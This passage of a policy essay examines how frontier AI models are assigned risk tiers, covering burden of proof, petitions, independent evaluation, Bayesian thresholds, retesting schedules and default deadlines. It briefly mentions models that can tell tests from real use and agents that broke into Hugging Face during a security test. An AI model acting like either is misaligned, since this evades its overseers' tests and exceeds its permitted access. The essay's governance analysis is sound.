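Safety cases can also fail because the people who write them want to reach a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. Placing the burden of proof on the developer does little good unless someone independent looks for mistakes in the case.

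The opposite view is that a claim of danger needs evidence like any other claim. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue that before a study concludes that openly released models increase a risk, it should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, and show how much risk the models add. They found that research at the time was insufficient to do this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Supporters can add that a developer can never prove that a model has no dangerous use, so a strict demand for proof of safety could block useful products indefinitely.

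That argument is strong when both sides can run the same tests, as they often can with an open model. It is much weaker when only the developer can examine the model. METR was able to examine as much as it did because Anthropic gave it access, and even then Anthropic could decline individual requests.

An intermediate approach splits the burden, so that a challenger must first make a credible case and the developer must then answer it. The AI Act already works this way for training compute, placing a model above a set amount in the upper tier unless its provider successfully argues against it. Supporters can say that this approach spares developers from answering every rumor and challengers from having to prove a case with evidence they cannot get.

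The developer may then face a lighter or heavier burden. Since *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), an employee who makes a basic case of discrimination in an American court can require the employer to give a legitimate reason for its decision, but the employee must still persuade the court. Similarly, the first stage of a species petition obliges the Fish and Wildlife Service to investigate but creates no presumption that the species qualifies. A stricter rule would treat the model as above the threshold until the developer showed otherwise.

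For AI, I expect even the milder rule would help, but the stricter one fits the problem better. Under the milder rule, a developer only has to give a reason, so it can cite confidential data and leave the challenger no better off. Under the stricter rule, staying silent hurts the developer's case, which gives it a motive to show its evidence to someone. The stricter rule would need an independent judge to decide whether the challenger's initial case was credible, because a developer could otherwise dismiss every challenge as too weak to answer.

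### A petition right for AI tiers

A petition right would let an outsider ask for a model to be moved up or down a tier and receive a reasoned answer. Drug and species petitions suggest several ways such a right could fail, though some of the likely problems are specific to AI.

A flood of requests is the best documented of these failures, as the backlog of species petitions shows. Whether it would happen with AI is conjecture. Only a few developers make frontier models, and each has a handful of leading ones, so many petitions would concern the same rating and could be settled with one answer. But AI can now draft a plausible petition in minutes, and a screener would have to read it. Requiring each petition to name the model, the threshold and new evidence would remove some of the weakest petitions.

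Rivals could also use petitions to slow one another down. Businesses with a stake in the outcome already take part in the older regimes. The kratom trade group that supports a ban on synthetic products represents sellers of the competing leaf, and a pharmaceutical company has challenged the order on medical marijuana. Neither case shows that a business filed a baseless petition to delay a competitor. AI developers have a similar motive, because a stricter tier can delay a rival's release. But a rival may also be one of the few outsiders with the skill and computing power to find a real error, so requiring petitioners to disclose their interests would be better than excluding competitors.

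Secrecy is a documented problem in AI, and the older regimes give little guidance on it. Petitions about marijuana or a rare fish could mostly rely on published studies. A petition about a model's hacking ability might have to include a working attack, and one about biology might describe how to make a weapon. The body receiving such a petition would need to keep parts of it confidential and still publish enough of its answer for others to judge. METR's work on Anthropic is a partial precedent, since METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, though not what had been redacted.

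Secrecy would be less of an obstacle for employees. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, and must promptly investigate any staff complaint that it has broken its own policy. But a mistaken rating reached by the correct procedure would not clearly count as a breach. If staff could also use the complaints process to dispute ratings, people who had already read the evidence would have a right to petition for a change.

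The hardest problem is that no public body in the United States has the power to act on a petition to change a model's tier. The DEA took years to reply to marijuana petitions, but it had the power to move the drug throughout that time. No American agency can move a model out of OpenAI's High tier, because the tier exists only in OpenAI's own framework. The European Commission can decide who belongs in the AI Act's upper tier, but it has no authority over a company's internal ratings either. Until a legislature creates a body with that authority, any right to petition would rest on a promise that the developer could withdraw.

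In its policy, Anthropic recommends governance by third parties as ultimately the best arrangement. Those parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. In the meantime, Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary agreements.

### Separating measurement from decision

A company that both evaluates its own model and sets the tier can bias either the evaluation or the decision. US drug law separates these roles, with HHS evaluating the drug and the DEA setting its schedule. At Anthropic, company experts draft the Risk Report and two executives, both co-founders, approve it. The policy bars outside reviewers from holding any financial interest in Anthropic but doesn't apply that rule to the people who make the decision.

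AI companies can also benefit from a high rating. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan. A finding that AI is speeding up the company's research is therefore good news for investors as well as a warning to safety researchers. This doesn't show that the November 10 finding was wrong, but it gives outsiders reason to want an independent measurement whichever way a company rules.

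METR is more independent than Anthropic's staff, though it relies on the companies it studies. METR acknowledges that several of them have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. Its terms with Anthropic also varied from one project to the next in 2026:

- For its September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.
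- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and their conclusions did not change.
- For the November studies, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so.

An evaluator that depends on a company for its next invitation may soften its criticism without being asked. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since it publicly faulted the February report and still got more access than it had expected for the November study. An evaluator would be more secure if it had a right to the evidence and had funding that the company could not cut off.

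Separation would not settle every dispute. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. If METR had had the power to rate the July models, it might well have left them below the threshold, since most of its researchers leaned that way. But the public would probably have read in August that the acceleration was close to 2, almost three months before METR could publish that figure.

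## How much evidence should each direction need, and how fast should the decision come?

A developer that bears the burden of proof still needs to know how strong its case must be. When METR examined whether the pace of Anthropic's research had doubled, the evidence was almost exactly at the threshold, and the company's policy did not specify how much doubt should lead to a higher rating. A simple rule from decision theory can set that level of doubt if someone is willing to estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be.

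### A rule for choosing the tier

Let p be the probability that a model is above a threshold. L is the cost of rating it too low, meaning the harm that the higher tier's controls would have prevented. C is the cost of rating it too high, meaning the burden of controls that the model did not need. Choosing the lower tier brings an expected loss of p × L, and choosing the higher tier brings an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The higher tier is the better choice when:

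p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the bar is 1 ÷ 10, so the model belongs in the higher tier once the chance that it is above the threshold exceeds 10 percent. If L equals C, the bar is 50 percent, and if L is 99 times C, it is 1 percent. These ratios, like the figures in the other worked examples, are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

The rule explains why thin evidence was enough to recommend controls on the opioid N-desethyl etonitazene, which had no known medical use, but would not be enough for a widely prescribed drug. It also shows how much the developer's conflict of interest can matter. Suppose L is nine times C, but the developer counts only a tenth of L because outsiders bear the rest. It then weighs 0.9C against C, and its bar rises from 10 percent to 53 percent. Even an honest developer with good tests could therefore rate its models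 too low.

The leading frameworks describe the standard of evidence in words. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches one tier when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. Companies can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to include a "safety margin" when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak tests, later gains in ability and safeguards that people get around, but the companies choose its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized OpenAI for not detailing the criteria its Safety Advisory Group uses to make decisions.

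One objection is that nobody can estimate p or L well enough to use the rule, and a precise number would hide that ignorance. This is a good reason not to decide by formula. But "cannot rule out" fits both a company that would upgrade a model at 5 percent and one that would wait for 50 percent. Publishing even a rough range would let outsiders tell them apart.

### What a clean test result is worth

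Suppose reviewers think a model is as likely to be above a threshold as below it, so p starts at 0.5. Their test detects the dangerous ability in 60 percent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of those that don't. A clean result therefore comes from 40 percent of the capable models and 95 percent of the others. After one clean result, the probability that the model is above the threshold is:

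(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30

The reviewers can repeat the calculation for each further test, starting from the new probability.

| Clean results | p if the tests fail independently | p if the tests share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Four | 0.03 | 0.20 |

With a bar of 10 percent, the reviewers need three clean results to justify the lower tier, and three are enough only if the tests fail independently. Tests of the same model often fail together, because one team may choose the tools and write the instructions for all of them. The last column assumes that every test misses the same fifth of capable models, perhaps because none of the tests supplies a tool those models need. Each test also misses a quarter of the remaining capable models by chance, so it still detects 60 percent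 of all capable models. In that case p never falls much below 0.20, however many tests the reviewers run.

Clean test results are even weaker evidence when a model can distinguish a test from real use. In September 2026, OpenAI listed this awareness as one of the limits on what its alignment tests of Astra showed.

An alarm changes p much more than a clean result does. In the same example, a single alarm raises p from 0.5 to 0.92, and an alarm after three clean and independent results raises it to 0.47. A developer can therefore have good grounds for an upgrade after one test but needs several different kinds of test for a downgrade. Upgrading after one test is reasonable only if false alarms are rare. If test questions had leaked into training data and pushed the false-alarm rate to 30 percent, the same alarm would raise p from 0.5 to only 0.67.

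### Separate bars for moving up and down

Estimates of p also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new benchmark or differently worded instructions. If the true probability is at the bar and errors are equally likely in both directions, each review puts the model above or below the bar by chance, so its rating changes at about half of all reviews.

Setting the bar for downgrades below the bar for upgrades, and adding a waiting period, prevents most of these changes. In the following example, the single-bar system uses 10 percent in both directions. The two-bar system also upgrades a model above 10 percent, but downgrades it only after three consecutive reviews below 4 percent.

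| Review | Estimate of p | Single bar | Two bars and a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| 2 | 12% | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | 9% | Lower | Higher |
| 4 | 11% | Higher | Higher |
| 5 | 7% | Lower | Higher |
| 6 | 13% | Higher | Higher |
| 7 | 3% | Lower | Higher |
| 8 | 2% | Lower | Higher |
| 9 | 2% | Lower | Lower |

The model changes tiers six times under the single bar and twice under the two-bar system. Each time, customers must adapt to new limits and staff must add or remove controls.

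The decision rule itself gives a reason for the lower bar. Before an upgrade, C includes the cost of building the safeguards as well as running them. Once they exist, keeping a model in the higher tier costs only the running expenses. If those are a third of the total, C falls from 1 to one third while L stays at 9:

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 9) = 3.6 percent

The bar should be lower still if the company plans to publish the model's weights after the downgrade, because it could not reverse a mistake.

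The wait protects against lucky results. If an estimate has a one in five chance of falling below the lower bar by luck, the chance of this happening three times in a row is less than 1 percent. As with clean tests, this holds only if the reviews' errors are independent, so each review should use at least some new methods.

The Red List's five-year rule guards mainly against relapse in a species that has recovered. When the estimate for an AI model falls without retraining, the cause is usually new tests or stronger defenses, so the wait gives reviewers time to check whether the new result holds up. They don't need to wait if they can identify a specific fault in the old evidence. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, 19 days after release because it had configured the test wrongly. If a similar fault were the only reason for a high rating, the developer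 could correct the rating at once.

### The cost of staying high

These rules keep many models in a tier where they don't belong. If 100 models each have a 4 percent chance of being above a threshold, about 96 of them are below it. Their developers pay for monitoring that protects nobody, and their users put up with refusals and delays. The rationale for accepting this waste is that the other four could do far more damage. People may also stop paying attention to a warning that stays in place indefinitely.

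In March 2002 the U.S. federal government created the Homeland Security Advisory System, which rated the threat of terrorism as green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) or red (severe). The level changed 17 times in eight years but never fell to green or blue, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. It reached red once, on August 10, 2006, according to Heritage's *The Current Threat Level*. On November 2, 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

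A task force reviewed the system in 2009 and found indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence", as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Its members disagreed about whether to scrap the colors. If the system survived, they wanted three levels, with "guarded" as the normal one, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). The task force also found that no staff were dedicated to managing the system in a crisis. It asked for written criteria and a protocol for applying them to new information, according to Security Debrief. Without such criteria, an official who lowered the level would probably have been blamed for the next attack, while leaving it at yellow carried little personal risk.

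In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its color-coded system with alerts that have a stated end date. Officials may extend an alert if they receive new information or the threat changes significantly, according to the announcement reproduced in the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*.

The Heritage Foundation blames the constantly raised level for public apathy. But it also complains that the alerts gave people nothing to do and that yellow and orange meant much the same, so it's unclear how much of the apathy the stuck level caused by itself. The threat may also have stayed high throughout. Unlike a color, an AI tier triggers controls that can work even if the public ignores the rating. The greater danger is that the people who run those controls will stop responding. OpenAI's internal monitors page staff who can stop a task, and staff who receive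 mostly false alarms may start to assume that every alarm is false.

AI scales have had unused levels too. OpenAI's original framework had four tiers, and its 2025 version kept only High and Critical. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that Low and Medium arguably had no effect, because every decent model was at least Medium and OpenAI was willing to release Medium models. It still says their removal is a loss, because they helped readers compare models.

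A scale can also have too few tiers at the top. Astra has reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity tier, so a more dangerous successor would fall in the same tier. The EU *Code of Practice* addresses this by requiring a company that uses tiers to include at least one that its model has not reached.

### How quickly a rating goes out of date

Suppose the best models' ability at some dangerous task doubles every four months. It would grow 1.7-fold in three months, 2.8-fold in six, 8-fold in a year and 64-fold in the two years that the Endangered Species Act allows for a listing. An eightfold rise on some measure, such as the length of task a model can complete, could take a company's models from well below a threshold to well above it between annual reviews, though it would not make them eight times as dangerous.

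One remedy is to set an alert far enough below the threshold that no model can cross the gap before the next test. With six months between tests, the alert would have to be at 35 percent of the threshold (1 ÷ 2.8), and with a year between them, at 12.5 percent. Google DeepMind uses alerts for this purpose and says it may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress makes the gap too small. But it describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the capability levels. At the assumed rate of growth, an alert at 80 percent of a threshold would give less than six weeks' warning.

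Anthropic once used a fixed sixfold buffer in its testing but dropped it in October 2024, judging that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be. That judgment is fair, but a company with no stated buffer has to rely more on frequent testing.

A decision also has to come while people are still using the model. The median species in the study by Puckett and colleagues waited 12.1 years, nearly four times as long as frontier-safety frameworks have existed. Even the quickest stage of that process, a first screening with a 90-day limit, would be slow for AI. If someone had filed a petition about Astra on the day of its release under the same limit, the screening would have been due on December 2, 2026, after AISI had published tests of Astra's successor.

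A slow decision can still be useful if customers keep using an old model, but speed matters more for an upgrade than for a downgrade. A late upgrade leaves people exposed for as long as the model stays in use, while a late downgrade mostly adds to the cost of safeguards the company already runs.

Much of the danger can arise before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so a rating due only at launch would have come too late to prevent it. The frameworks deal with internal use in different ways:

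- Google DeepMind requires its full capability assessment before a new model's first release outside the company. For thresholds that concern misuse, it requires safeguards against harmful use only for outside releases, though it also requires adequate security for the weights.
- OpenAI covers agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance what its systems can do. For Astra it also added alignment tests that a model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access.
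- Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones.

Anthropic's 30 days start when the company reaches its conclusion, so staff could use a model for months before then. Starting the 30 days when a model first gets broad internal access would prevent this. Developers would object that they often learn what a model can do by using it, and that many internal versions never become products. They could run automated tests before broad access and save slower, more expensive tests for versions that came close to a threshold, which would address most of that objection.

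### How often developers retest

The frameworks set dates for reviews, list events that require a new assessment, or do both. These reviews don't always cover the same things, and a scheduled report may analyze existing evidence without repeating every test.

| Framework | Scheduled review | Events that call for another |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model that poses significantly greater risks |
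| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No fixed interval for tests; risk categories reviewed periodically | New frontier model; major change such as allowing fine-tuning; unexpected gain in ability |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed interval for models; framework reviewed at least yearly | First outside release; later version with material gains |
| EU *Code of Practice* | Report on the most capable models every six months; framework assessed every 12 months | Changed abilities or use; serious incident; better testing methods |

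The EU code waives the six-month update if the model's abilities, behavior and access to tools have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as about as safe as an accepted reference model, or safer. Waiting for the new model avoids duplicate work, but if its release is delayed, the old assessment stays in use longer.

The information in Anthropic's reports can also be older than the publication date suggests. Each report describes its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next may not appear for six months, so readers may be relying on information seven months old. If ability doubled every four months, it would have grown more than threefold in that time. The separate analyses of significantly more capable models reduce this problem but don't cover gradual gains.

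Testing more often is not always better, because repeating a test with the same blind spot adds almost nothing. The worked example therefore supports Anthropic's decision to drop its three-month schedule for full assessments. The EU code instead combines frequent light tests with occasional full assessments. Companies choose when to run the light tests, such as on a set date, at a certain amount of training computation or when there is a change in who has access. If the results suggest a larger risk, companies must test more thoroughly.

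An event-based schedule depends on someone noticing the event. A new tool from an outside programmer might make an old model much better at finding software flaws without anyone at the company realizing it. Testing on fixed dates catches such gradual changes but can miss a sudden jump the week after a test. Requiring a new assessment at the event or the date, whichever comes first, covers more cases than either schedule alone.

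Forecasts could help companies decide when to run their next full assessment. The EU *Code of Practice* requires companies to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached. METR (2025) released a template framework that any company may copy, with separate parts on these timelines and on updating reports. A company that expected to cross a threshold in four to eight months, for instance, would have little reason to schedule its next full assessment a year away. A mistaken forecast could leave a dangerous gap between tests, so companies should be able to use forecasts to bring a test forward but not to delay it past the latest permitted date.

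### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline has little effect if nothing happens when someone misses it. When the Fish and Wildlife Service misses one, the species usually stays unprotected until the agency acts or a court forces it to. AI frameworks could use the opposite default. If a developer had not made a decision within, say, 30 days of an alert, the model would move to the higher tier until the developer decided. If the deadline for a downgrade passed, the model would stay in its current tier.

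The EU code sets firmer deadlines for reporting harm than for reconsidering a risk rating, even though reconsidering it might have prevented the harm. A company must make its first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If a company learns that its risk assessment may no longer hold, the code only requires an update within "a reasonable amount of time".

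OpenAI settled Astra's rating in less than four weeks, which suggests that 30 days can be enough in cybersecurity, but that would be far too short for a laboratory trial in biology. A developer that couldn't finish in time would have to accept the higher tier for a while. The default is meant to have this effect, but a small company might struggle with the cost.

False alarms would make this worse. With ten independent tests that each give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a harmless model has about a 40 percent chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The default should therefore apply when the combined evidence puts p above the bar, and a single weak alarm should only lead to more tests. But if a model has convincingly carried out a dangerous task unaided, that demonstration is enough to show that it has the capability.

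A developer could also keep the decision period from starting by choosing not to run a test or not to call its result an alert. Triggers that outsiders can observe, such as a release or a test published by a government institute, would be harder to avoid, but they would still miss dangers in models that the developer used only internally.

### Provisional tiers that end or need renewal

A provisional tier lets a developer act quickly without claiming that a model has crossed the threshold, but the rule for ending it matters as much as the speed. A temporary drug order lapses unless the DEA makes it permanent, which protects people from indefinite control without a full case. The same rule would be dangerous for AI. Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4 was still ambiguous after nine months, so an automatic expiry at six months would have removed the safeguards before the question was settled.

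Renewal is safer if the model stays in the higher tier until the developer has good evidence for a lower one. But renewal can become a habit. Congress repeatedly extended the temporary order on fentanyl-related substances without requiring anyone to evaluate the class. A developer might likewise repeat last year's paragraph about uncertainty, and the model's temporary placement would in effect become permanent.

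To prevent this, each renewal could require new tests and a statement of what result would end the provisional rating. The EU *Code of Practice* has a similar requirement for the opposite decision. A company that decides a model's risks are acceptable must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs.

The code also allows a company to submit its full report up to 15 business days late if the EU's AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must immediately provide an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. This avoids holding up a release for missing documents, but the model can be on the market before officials have seen the full test results. For a model near a threshold, a short, unnecessary delay would usually do less harm than a premature release.

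### Rating a whole family at once

Developers release new versions so often that investigating each one separately would take up much of their testing capacity. OpenAI added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card 19 days after publishing it. Google DeepMind treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run, but it checks later versions for material gains. Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together in its Risk Reports and to justify each grouping.

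A rating given to a whole model family can be too high or too low for a particular model. A small version may lack the ability that put a larger one in a high tier, and a later version may gain abilities from further training on the same base. OpenAI has noted that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before, so a shared training run is now weaker evidence of similar ability.

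Fentanyl-related substances raised the same problem, since some members of that class appear to be inactive. AI developers have an advantage over drug regulators because they can test every model in a family before anyone uses it. They could let new versions inherit a high rating at once, and remove it from any version that tests clearly below the threshold. A low rating should pass to a new version only after quick tests find no material gain in capability. A version retrained for hacking or biology should get its own full assessment.
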